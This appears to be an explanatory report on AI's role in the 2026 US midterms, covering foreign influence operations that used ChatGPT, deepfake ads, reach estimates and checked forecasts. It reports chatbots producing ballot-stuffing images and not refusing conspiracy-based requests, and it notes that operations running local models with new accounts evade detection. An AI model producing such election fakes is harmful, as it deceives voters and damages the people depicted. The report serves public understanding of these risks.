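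A voter who asked a chatbot about the video could therefore have received false confirmation. Uploading the clip might not have helped either. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots in 2026, and most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated it (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

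Another Russian network, Matryoshka, had been posting on X since early September. Its AI-generated clips carried the logos of real news outlets and showed Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities attacking Democrats. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, identified the network. Some clips promoted the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals, and scores of others falsely accused Democratic candidates of corruption, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Russian fakes that imitate trusted news brands increased by 850% in a year, according to NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*.

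A third Russian operation worked more slowly. In August, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose index of countries' "sovereignty" rated Russia favorably. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs of their origin. They used it mainly for social media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were plagiarized from elsewhere on the internet.

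One of the operators also used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen channels on the messaging app Telegram. One channel, American Observer, posed as an American news outlet and promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operation criticised the United States and other Western countries, but OpenAI did not describe it as an attempt to help or hurt particular candidates.

### China and Iran

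The Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June were about technology policy. One group of ChatGPT users posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to write comments, create comic strips and edit images, which they posted with links to real news stories. OpenAI named this operation "Data Center Bandwagon" in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI thinks the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients, partly because they uploaded internal work reports to ChatGPT.

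A second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons and short comments against US trade policy. Its users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. They wrote in Simplified Chinese, used terms common in China's police system and called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

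Data centres were also an issue in the Texas Senate race, so posts like these could in principle have affected votes. But OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread much beyond the operators' own accounts. OpenAI depends on new data centres and so had a reason to publicise foreign opposition to them, which makes this finding more believable. The operation is not evidence of how many real Americans oppose data centres, since the operators were exploiting an existing concern.

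Iranian operators used ChatGPT to invent seven Western journalists and write nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Real small and medium-sized news outlets around the world published the articles. Some of the outlets were American, according to Langmoen's *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. The operators also posted comments in bulk, and became more active after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026.

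OpenAI called this operation "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on October 8. The operation focused on hostility to the United States rather than the midterms. The same report covered a Russian operation that mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. That operation hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

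Foreign operators have also used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan propaganda campaigns, including choosing whom to target. In mid-October, US officials and researchers worried that someone might do the same in the midterms, but it was not clear that anyone had (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*).

### How many people the operations reached

The published figures count different things, so they can't be added together or ranked.

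| Operation | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-1516's Talarico video | More than 850,000 in its first day; more than 1.3 million for one post | Views on X |
| Matryoshka's celebrity videos | Up to 200,000 in a post's first hour | Views on X, inflated by bots |
| Telegram channels linked to the Burke Institute operation | Generally 10,000 to 20,000 each | Followers |
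| Iran's invented journalists | Nearly 100 | Articles, not readers |
| China's two operations | Little or none for most posts | Visible reactions from other users |

View counts are the easiest of these figures to fake. Bloomberg found that Matryoshka's posts could reach 200,000 views within an hour and then stop gaining any, whereas a post that real people share usually keeps gaining views for a while. Matryoshka's posts also drew almost no likes or reposts. If just one in a thousand of 200,000 real viewers had liked a clip, it would have 200 likes.

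The operators may inflate view counts to make a post look popular to real users or to impress whoever pays them, so a large count is poor evidence that Americans saw the clip. Likes and reposts are somewhat better evidence, but bots can produce those too, and someone may repost a video to mock it.

The Talarico video probably reached more real people than the celebrity clips did. X suspended the account that first posted it, but copies remained online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. The number of people who saw it is still unknown. View counts can overstate its audience in Texas, because one person can view a post several times, many X users live outside the state, and some views may have come from bots. They can also understate the video's reach, because a count for one post misses the copies, and nobody has published how many people heard the accusation from a chatbot.

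OpenAI grades operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far content has spread beyond the accounts that planted it. It put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, for operations that stay on one platform and do not spread outside their own network. It placed the Burke Institute operation at the lower end of Category Three, which it described as activity on multiple platforms with some signs of reaching authentic audiences.

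The scale is useful because it does not depend on view counts, but it does not measure persuasion. A fake can become widely known because journalists expose it, perhaps without convincing anyone.

Even under generous assumptions, the Talarico video would have had only a small effect on the result. If each of its 1.3 million views came from a different Texas voter, and it made one viewer in a hundred switch from Talarico to Ken Paxton, 13,000 people would have switched. That would have cut Talarico's winning margin of 1.2 million votes by 26,000, or about 2%. To reverse the result, the video would have had to make about 46% of those viewers switch. It may have done much more harm to the people whose names and faces the operators used than to Talarico.

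### Research on whether such operations work

The best-known study of how a foreign operation affected American voters covers the 2016 election, before generative AI. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers from American Twitter users with data on which posts by Russian influence accounts appeared in their feeds. A small minority of users accounted for most of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw far more of the posts than others. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

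Most of the people the Russian accounts reached were thus already likely to vote for Trump, which left little room for persuasion. But the study covered only Twitter. It did not test whether the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats in 2016 affected the race through news coverage. Exposure was also not random, so the researchers had to rely on statistical adjustments. The study could not have detected a very small effect.

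Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) examined a website with ties to Russia before and after it began using generative AI to write articles. AI let the operators publish more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, the later articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

More articles do not automatically bring more readers, because people have limited attention, but they can raise the chance that at least one reaches a large audience. If each fake has a 0.5% chance of reaching a large real audience, an operation that releases 100 fakes has a 39% chance of at least one success, and one that releases 300 has a 78% chance. The typical fake would fail in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss most of what AI had changed.

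Administration officials told Congress in September 2026 that the spread of AI tools had widened the range of foreign actors running influence operations to include the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia Hezbollah and others with fewer resources.

Lindsay argues that too many things influence voters for anyone to isolate one operation's effect on an election, so official US investigations have focused on how common the operations are and how they work. Researchers could still test a foreign fake on volunteers, as others have done with domestic deepfakes, but they would have to show the volunteers a damaging lie about a real candidate.

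### What the US government stopped telling the public

In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and other agencies issued public statements about foreign threats to the election, sometimes more than once a week. In September 2026, officials told Congress that they would write two more classified reports before the vote but would release no more declassified information or public warnings. An assessment of threats to the midterms, due in May, had only recently arrived. The agencies' review of the 2024 election, finished in 2025, was still classified.

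The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had publicly identified Russian fakes in past elections, did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the videos of Talarico and Brown.

In a televised address in the summer, Trump said that China had acquired 220 million American voter files. But Matishak noted that the data is publicly accessible, and that the documents the White House released contained nothing new about weaknesses in election systems.

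The public heard about the intelligence agencies' October assessment mainly from two Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes. They said that Russia was trying to harm their party and undermine confidence in the vote, and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). China's efforts were more targeted than Russia's, according to DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (2026). Himes saw no sign that any country had the ability or the intent to tamper with the election itself.

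Warner and Himes's claim that Russia opposed Democrats was consistent with the agencies' classified review of 2024, which had found that Russia tried to help Trump and hurt Kamala Harris. The two lawmakers had a partisan interest in making the claim, but they also thought Russia might go after Republicans who support Ukraine, which would not help the Democrats' case against Trump.

The public silence followed cuts to the offices that tracked foreign influence. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that countered foreign disinformation. In August, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its main functions elsewhere. The center coordinated the intelligence agencies' work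 on foreign influence.

Bondi said she wanted to free resources for more pressing priorities and prevent the abuse of prosecutors' powers. Rubio said his department's office had helped to censor Americans. Gabbard's office called the center redundant and accused the Biden administration of using it to justify suppressing speech.

The government's concern about speech has some basis, because an official who calls a true story foreign disinformation can discredit it. In 2020, dozens of former intelligence officials wrote that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation, but the laptop was real. However, an agency can announce that a video came from Russia without asking a platform to remove anything. The censorship argument is therefore a better reason to limit the government's contact with platforms than to stop publishing evidence.

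People interviewed for DiMolfetta's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) said that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners weakened before the midterms. Platforms that receive fewer government warnings have to find more of the fake accounts themselves. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages between operators, while outside researchers mostly have to rely on public posts.

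Congress kept some access to the intelligence agencies' information. Himes obtained a promise of real-time updates through election day, and both lawmakers reported better access under Jay Clayton, who now leads the agencies. The agencies may therefore know much about 2026 that the public does not. No agency appears to have published an assessment of foreign influence since the vote.

### Limited effect or limited detection?

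The known operations probably had little effect on the results. Few real people saw the Matryoshka clips or the Chinese posts, and the Talarico video could not plausibly have changed who won in Texas. It is unclear how much investigators missed.

Investigators find some operations much more easily than others. Linvill recognised Storm-1516 partly because it reused old methods and accounts. OpenAI can see what people do with ChatGPT, but not what they do with a model that runs on their own computers. In February, the company reported that Chinese plans for "cyber special operations" emphasise locally run Chinese models. An operation that used new accounts and a locally run model would avoid both kinds of detection.

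The Iranian articles show that this is a practical problem. Linvill said the text "looked and felt and read authentic", and legitimate outlets published it. OpenAI caught the operators because they had used its product. If they had run a model on their own machines, outlets might still be publishing articles under the seven journalists' names.

A hidden operation is nevertheless very unlikely to have changed the national result. It would have had to reach millions of people, many of whom would have noticed and shared its messages even if nobody knew who was behind them. An undetected effect is more plausible in a small race. According to Lindsay, China has typically targeted lesser-known candidates who criticise its government. If 2,000 votes separate two House candidates, just over 1,000 people switching sides can change the winner. A false story could reach that many voters through local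 chat groups without a national research team noticing.

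## Warnings before the election compared with what happened

Campaigns used much more AI, as some had predicted in 2025 and 2026. Fake videos also appeared close to the vote, as experts had warned, but nobody has identified one that changed a result. Sceptics expected AI to change few votes, and they may be right, but no study of the 2026 ads has tested this.

### What people predicted

In November 2025, Linzer and Harper, analysts at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, warned newsletter readers in *Countdown to the Midterms* (2025) that the success of 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". In Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025), Linzer called what voters had seen so far "the tip of the iceberg", and Harper expected campaigns' self-restraint to keep eroding in 2026. The group also warned that AI could help foreign governments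 interfere and could automate voter suppression.

Candidates had already begun to experiment with AI. In Virginia, John Reid, the losing Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him. In New York, Andrew Cuomo, who also lost, briefly posted a deepfake ad that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes.

Two Schneier on Security essays from October 2025 made predictions that are easier to check. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one political side would account for most of the AI use. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicted that Washington would probably set no limits, and that years of deepfaked memes from the official White House account would desensitise voters. Gross's *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation* (2025),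 published the same month, reported that technology experts expected misinformation to spread more easily because the government had cut cybersecurity work and platforms had cut content moderation.

In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* predicted that people would use deepfakes to frighten voters into staying at home. In May, Thessalia Merivaki, an elections expert then at Georgetown University, saw a "high possibility" that someone would use AI to confuse voters, particularly close to the election (quoted in Capital News Service's *Experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to AI*, 2026).

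Many warnings described only a possibility, so they are hard to check against what happened. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) appeared a month before the vote, and no outcome in November could have proved its title wrong. None of these forecasters said outright that a deepfake would change the result of a particular race. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, had come closer around the 2024 elections, when she called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI election panic*.

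*Don't Panic Yet*, a July 2025 paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that mass persuasion is hard and that politicians' own willingness to lie mattered much more than AI. A shorter version from the Reuters Institute predicts that AI will not upend democracy "anytime soon". Who Targets Me's *Why didn’t AI ‘happen’ in 2024’s elections?* lists reasons why AI mattered so little, including that professionals don't invent damaging material about opponents, because it hurts their own campaign.

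The table applies the same rule to every forecaster. A forecast counts as "happened" if someone documented the event, and as "did not happen" if the event would have been hard to miss and nobody saw it. Claims about votes, turnout or trust count as "cannot be judged" if nobody measured the effect.

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns will use more deepfakes and other AI | Linzer and Harper, 2025 | Happened | At least 220 AI ads by October 11 |
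| One side will do most of it | Schneier on Security, October 2025 | Happened, for ads | Republicans paid for about nine-tenths |
| Washington will set no limits | Schneier on Security, October 2025 | Happened | No general federal rule on AI ads |
| Voters will become desensitised | Schneier on Security, October 2025 | Cannot be judged | 95% object to fakes of opponents, but nobody tracked reactions over time |
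| AI will spread misinformation about the midterms | 85% of Americans in a Marist poll, March 2026 | Happened | Fake videos; about two in five voters said AI ads had fooled them |
| Someone will use AI to confuse voters near the election | Merivaki, May 2026 | Happened | False videos about James Talarico and Sherrod Brown |
| A deepfake will change a major result | Many people feared it, few predicted it | Did not happen, as far as anyone knows | Talarico and Brown won |
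| Fakes will frighten people away from voting | Biometric Update, February 2026 | Cannot be judged | Fakes spread, but nobody measured their effect on turnout |
| AI will automate voter suppression | Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025 | Did not happen on a large scale | Some false texts, with no known link to AI |
| Foreign states will use AI to interfere | Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025 | Happened, as influence operations | Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations |
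| AI ads will erode trust | Experts quoted by Axios, September 2026 | Cannot be judged | The best poll ended in August |
| AI will not upend democracy soon | Reuters Institute, 2025 | Happened | No known upheaval |
| AI will change few votes | *Don't Panic Yet*, 2025 | Cannot be judged | No study of the 2026 ads |
| Professionals will not fake their opponents | Who Targets Me, after 2024 | Did not happen | The Republican Senate committee, Ken Paxton and Mike Collins all did |

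The prediction about one side is less certain for uses of AI outside advertising. In 2025 the Democratic side had far more money for campaign technology. Higher Ground Labs had invested $50 million since 2017, while its Republican counterpart, Startup Caucus, had announced only one investment since 2022, of $50,000. Democrats may have used AI heavily for work that voters don't see, such as fundraising and research.

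The Washington Examiner predicted in June that deepfakes would play a significant role in an election for the first time. Deepfakes did get a lot of attention, but if "significant" means that they changed many votes, this is another prediction that nobody can judge.

### False voting information

Some voters in Fulton County, Georgia, received texts with false information about polling place changes. Election watchdogs did not know who had sent them or whether the deception was intentional, according to AP's *US Midterm Polls* (2026). On election day, Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said that "a few voters" had reported misleading texts, and told people to check their polling place on the state's website (95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026)). Neither report mentions AI, and short texts like these are easy to write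 without it.

AI did produce frightening videos of polling places. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Masked Police Officers Walking Around Polling Station* (2026) debunked one in September. A similar video, possibly the same one, showed immigration agents at a voting site. People who shared it claimed it depicted what President Trump wanted for November, according to Newsroom America's *PolitiFact Reports Fear Over ICE at Polls* (2026). Many of them were therefore probably trying to warn voters rather than keep them at home, but such a warning can also scare people.

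In a September poll by the University of California San Diego, 40% of respondents thought immigration officers were at least somewhat likely to appear at their local polling place. The share was higher among minorities, who might have had the most reason to stay away. But voters had other reasons for this fear. In May, Trump had not ruled out sending the National Guard or immigration agents to polling places, and in September Democrats and voting rights groups sued to prevent it. Turnout figures can't show how many people stayed home out of fear, or how many of them did so because of a video.

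Criminals also used AI. Markovic's *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (2026) reported an FBI warning in October about cloned voices, fake political committees and phony voter registration pages. Someone who fills in a fake registration form may wrongly believe they can vote, even if the scammer only wanted their data. The security company Check Point found that about 1,300 web addresses registered in January contained "election" and 2,957 contained "vote" (PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026)). Many of these presumably belonged to real campaigns and civic groups, so the counts are weak evidence of how much fraud followed.

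Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes how Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and AI search summaries with questions about when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. The answers were mostly accurate, at about 92 to 95%, but less accurate in Spanish.

Only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them asked one question about how to vote, and 5 to 8% of the answers were wrong, then between 4 and 6 adults in every 1,000 got a wrong answer. AI search summaries may have misled more people, because about four in ten likely voters had received election information from one. If each of them also asked one question, the same error rate would give 2 or 3 wrong answers per 100 likely voters.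 Far fewer people must have lost their vote this way, since many asked about other things and a wrong answer often does no harm.

Researchers also worried about fabricated evidence of fraud. In tests before the election, several chatbots produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Toluse Olorunnipa called the results "ominous" in an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). According to Xinhua, the Brennan Center found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not refuse requests for images based on familiar election conspiracies.

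Yet some fraud rumours spread in November without such images. One post, shared nearly 10,000 times, claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent Democratic ballots in Houston. Its pictures showed FBI vehicles from Atlanta and ballots from San Francisco, according to *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a fact-check of election rumours by the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻. The account was labelled as comedy and gave April 1 as its birthday. A hoax about the FBI seizing voting machines also came from a self-described comedian's account, according to Lead Stories' *FBI, DHS Did NOT Seize Voting Machines In Texas And Arizona* (2026). In Westchester County, New York, a real fault in scanning ballots prompted baseless theories that Democrats were suppressing Republican votes.

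### Failed forecasts, risks and prevented harms

Who Targets Me's sceptical prediction that professionals would not fake their opponents is the clearest failure in the table. A national party committee faked an opponent in 2026. Some of the group's other reasons for scepticism have held up better, including that most people are hard to persuade and that foreign campaigns usually reach few voters.

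The absence of a decisive deepfake in 2024 and 2026 is weak evidence against people who warned of a modest risk, though it would be strong evidence against anyone who had called one nearly certain. Suppose one analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a deepfake will visibly decide a major race, and another thinks the chance is 2%. If it doesn't happen, the first analyst had given that outcome a probability of 80% and the second had given it 98%. An observer who had found them equally credible should now favour the second analyst's estimate with a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.80), or 55%. A second uneventful election would raise this to 60%.

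Precautions may also have prevented some of the harm. The best evidence concerns campaigns' own restraint in 2024. Harper told Route Fifty that campaigns held back that year mainly because their staff believed voters would punish candidates for making deepfakes. That belief began to weaken in 2025, partly because the White House and Trump were posting AI videos themselves, and AI ads then multiplied. The increase is consistent with restraint having kept deepfakes rare, but the tools also became better and cheaper over the same period.

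The evidence that technology companies' safeguards worked is mixed. In 2024, Meta and OpenAI said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, Tuquero reported. In 2026, OpenAI stopped the Iranian operators who had invented seven journalists. But the Brennan Center still found significant flaws in tests that, according to Ahmed, ran from February to August 2026, with a follow-up in October. If few people used AI to fake evidence of fraud, a more likely reason than the safeguards is that old photographs worked just as well.

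Candidates' preparations probably explain little of the difference between the warnings and what happened. More than a dozen members of Congress from both parties told NOTUS that they had no emergency plan for an election deepfake (*Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared*).

Fact-checkers were better organised. Lead Stories joined the Associated Press and five other newsrooms to track false claims about the midterms. In late October, Lead Stories debunked a fake television report that Troy Jackson, a former president of the Maine Senate, had threatened to cut staff in half with an axe. The station's manager confirmed the clip was fake, and a detection tool rated its audio 99.1% likely to be AI-generated, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026). A quick correction may stop a fake from spreading,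 but nobody knows how many voters saw the clip without the correction.

### What 2026 adds to the verdict on 2024

Analysts also found little sign that AI had changed the results of elections in 2024. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute wrote that people had used AI maliciously in most major elections that year, but that evidence of a measurable effect on any result was lacking. Daniel Schiff told Tuquero that there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places. Brookings thought it "impetuous" to conclude that AI had not mattered in the 2024 election, because researchers had so little data.

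The two conclusions sound similar, but the one about 2024 was based on there being little AI content. The Wesleyan Media Project found at most $50,000 of spending on it that year. At the usual cost per vote of Senate advertising, that would have gained at most 250 votes nationwide, compared with about 935,000 for the spending that Deck reported in 2026.

However, the increase weakens the most alarming predictions. If an event occurs in none of *n* independent cases, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. If none of the 71 examples in New York University's 2024 archive visibly decided a race, the chance that any one example would do so could still have been as high as 4%. If none of the 220 ads on the October 2026 list did, the limit is 1.4%. This calculation is rough because many of the ads targeted the same few candidates and so aren't fully independent. It also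 covers only effects large enough to notice.

Paul Barrett's point from 2024 that nobody needed AI to mislead voters fits the Houston ballot hoax well, but it fits attacks on candidates less well than it did then. In 2024, the Russian network Storm-1516 hired an actor to accuse Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run, while the accuser in its 2026 video about Talarico was probably AI-generated.

Assessments of AI's role in the 2026 midterms may also change. David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, told Tech Brew that the public did not understand the 2016 election as it does today until around 2018, after a special counsel had begun investigating. He thought AI might make the evidence harder to find, because personalised misinformation could circulate in targeted ads and encrypted messages. According to Schneier on Security, the most important uses of AI in the midterms might not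 come to light until 2027 or later.

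## Why campaigns are likely to keep using AI ads

AI-generated ads can be worth making even if they win no more votes than ordinary ones, because they cost much less to produce. The saving matters most in small races and very little in a Senate race, where most of the money goes to airtime. Campaigns also want speed, news coverage and donations, and many fear falling behind. Much of the evidence for these other benefits comes from people who sell AI services or already use them.

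### Cheaper ads

Phil Vangelakos, managing partner of the Republican firm Push Digital Group, has given the most specific public figures. In Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns*, he said a traditional producer would charge $20,000 or $30,000 for a television ad, while one employee can make one with AI in a few hours. His firm sells AI ads, so he has a reason to exaggerate the difference. But he also said the firm now accepts clients it used to turn down, which suggests its costs have fallen.

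Another Republican firm, FP1 Strategies, used AI to generate the studio, audience and contestants for "Name That Nancy", a mock game show made for a super PAC in South Carolina's Republican primary for governor. Trent Wisecup, a partner at the firm, said in Campaigns & Elections' *‘A Parody Tool’* that the ad took a day to make and that the client paid only the production fee. In Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026), the conservative organiser Mark Meckler put the cost of an AI-made commercial at almost zero, which seems to ignore staff time.

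The National Republican Senatorial Committee has less reason to oversell the technology, since it makes ads for its own use. In autumn 2025 it told the news site NOTUS that AI can save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work". None of these sources published accounts that would let an outsider check the savings.

Suppose a filmed ad costs $25,000, the middle of Vangelakos' range. He gave no price for the AI version, so assume it costs $1,000 for a few hours of one employee's time. A campaign that chooses the AI version saves $24,000 and spends it on airtime. The table shows the effect on three campaigns with different budgets for making and airing one ad.

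| Total budget | Airtime with the filmed ad | Airtime with the AI ad | Extra airtime | Persuasiveness the AI ad needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $35,000 | $59,000 | 69% | 59% of the filmed ad's |
| $650,000 | $625,000 | $649,000 | 3.8% | 96% |
| $5 million | $4,975,000 | $4,999,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The last column divides the filmed ad's airtime by the AI ad's, assuming that each extra dollar of airtime works as well as the one before. For the campaign with $60,000, the AI ad is the better choice even if it is a third less persuasive. The campaign with $5 million would gain only about 120 votes from its $24,000 saving, at the $200 per vote that Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated for Senate races.

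In the Syracuse University study of commercials, AI-made ads scored 14% lower than human-made ones on short-term sales impact. If political ads lost that much persuasiveness, the loss would outweigh the saving for the two larger campaigns but not for the smallest one. But a large campaign can save more by making many ads. Making twenty ads with AI instead of filming them would save $480,000, nearly a tenth of the $5 million.

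The $650,000 budget is close to what sponsors had spent on running the average ad on the Wesleyan Media Project's list, which was about $620,000 based on totals Rogelberg reported in October. The saving on production is therefore too small to explain why sponsors spent so much on these ads. They may have valued AI more for what it let them show. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that fakes like those of James Talarico once needed "a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble.

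In small races, the saving could determine whether a candidate has a professional ad at all. Campaigns & Elections cites a University of Texas at Austin report that found local campaigns were more likely than national ones to use generative AI, largely because national campaigns avoid risk. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* predicts that AI campaign tools will spread to candidates for state legislatures and school boards if they become popular. Few researchers track advertising in these races, so they may miss much of the growth.

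Consultants also profit from these ads whether or not the ads win votes. "It would be foolish not to take that work," Vangelakos said of the small campaigns his firm can now serve.

### Speed and many versions

AI lets campaigns produce some ads faster. "Name That Nancy" took a day to make and didn't require a weeklong shoot. The Republican Senate committee used AI to show the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer saying aloud something he had recently told a news outlet. Speed could help late in a campaign, because ads' effects fade quickly and voters may cast their ballots before a slower reply reaches them. But nobody appears to have measured whether faster replies win votes.

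A week after the election, Wisecup wrote in *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026) that AI had added "significant hours" to his working week. He used to write a script that a client would approve in about five minutes. Now he revises each script for a big campaign until Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both give it top marks. This is compatible with his earlier account of AI's speed, because AI can replace actors and sets even if writers spend longer revising. If firms bill for the extra hours, their clients save less.

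Cheap production also lets a campaign make more versions of an ad. Streaming services allow advertisers to show different ads to different households, but Campaigns & Elections' *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* argues that production costs and delays have limited how much campaigns do this. AI reduces those costs and delays, though Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring messages to individual readers. Few campaigns seem to use AI for targeting. Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that, of 68 campaign professionals surveyed, 23% used it to target voters and 53% used it for ad content.

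Campaigns have a better reason to make several versions, test them all on voters and air the best. In the 2020 tests of ads for offices below president, the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If five AI versions varied that much, the best would be about 0.6 points better than a typical one. With 500 viewers per version, a campaign would often pick the wrong one, but if researchers adjusted for viewers' earlier opinions, the highest-scoring version would still be about 0.2 points better than a typical one on average. The real gain would probably be smaller, since versions of one ad differ less than separate ads do. The campaign would also have to pay 2,500 people to watch.

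Some firms try to avoid that expense by testing ads on simulated voters. Axios reports that Republicans use a platform called Aaru, which builds groups of AI agents to resemble the voters in an area and predicts how those voters will respond to an ad. Users told Axios that it is much faster and cheaper than polling. Wisecup claims that his own panel of two simulated voters, one man and one woman, rivals the best focus groups he has sat in. Neither account compares the simulated answers with real voters' reactions to the same ads, so neither supports the claim that these tests find more persuasive ads.

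### Free coverage, online attention and donations

There is fairly good evidence that using AI gets campaigns free news coverage. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) describes three 2024 presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. Another candidate, Shamaine Daniels of Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic caller to phone voters. All four received wide media coverage but lost their races.

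Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York wanted the same kind of attention. His ad showing him as a subway driver and stock trader drew immediate criticism, but his spokesperson, Rich Azzopardi, told NOTUS that it had worked as intended. Commercials for the New Jersey governor's race were filling local airtime, so the campaign wanted an odd, cartoonish ad that "broke through". Cuomo also lost. Coverage will probably be harder to win as AI ads become common, because each new one will be less newsworthy.

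AI ads also attract attention online, though much of it probably comes from people who can't vote in the race. FiftyPlusOne suggests the attention may still bring in followers and donations, but calls this speculation.

If AI ads raise more money than they cost, campaigns will keep running them even if no voter changes sides. No sponsor appears to have published figures on how much an AI ad raised. The Republican Senate committee told Axios that it used AI to identify new small donors, but that is data analysis rather than advertising. Some campaigns probably have private figures, because they can count the donations that follow a fundraising ad much more easily than the votes.

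### Fear of falling behind

In the survey of 68 campaign professionals, 74% said AI would be essential for staying competitive within one or two election cycles. Four political newsletter authors and consultants ran the survey online, so it may have attracted people with an unusual interest in AI.

A larger survey found similar expectations. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) questioned 213 of its members in March for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), and 85% expected to use AI more in the 2026 midterms than in the 2024 cycle. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology told NOTUS that consultants expected more pressure to use AI aggressively, and that the wish to stay competitive "might push campaigns to push boundaries."

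These surveys are good evidence that the fear exists, but the fear is mostly about AI in general. At most 16% of AAPC's respondents listed generating videos, graphics and other creative content among the most valuable uses of AI, and more chose summarising research or drafting internal documents. David Kanevsky, whose firm helped run the survey, predicted in 2025 that AI would not show up in the advertising voters see. It has, but he was right that consultants would find AI most useful for internal work.

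Campaigns can reasonably fear falling behind without AI ads, even if the ads give neither party a lasting advantage. Suppose AI lets one campaign buy 4% more airtime. Its opponent can match this by raising more money or by using AI too. Once both sides use AI, their extra ads largely cancel out, but a campaign that goes back to filming loses its extra 4% of airtime.

### From wariness to open use

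Jackson and Harper conducted 20 interviews with consultants, vendors and others from October to December 2024 for a study published in November 2025. At the time of the interviews, campaigns were wary of generative AI because they expected the press and public to react badly. That caution was already fading by the time the study appeared. In September 2025, the Republican Senate committee had released an ad made entirely with AI against Roy Cooper, a Democratic Senate candidate in North Carolina.

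President Trump's use of AI imagery probably contributed to the change. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Tuquero it was "a really normalizing force." New video generators probably helped too, including Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2, both released in 2025.

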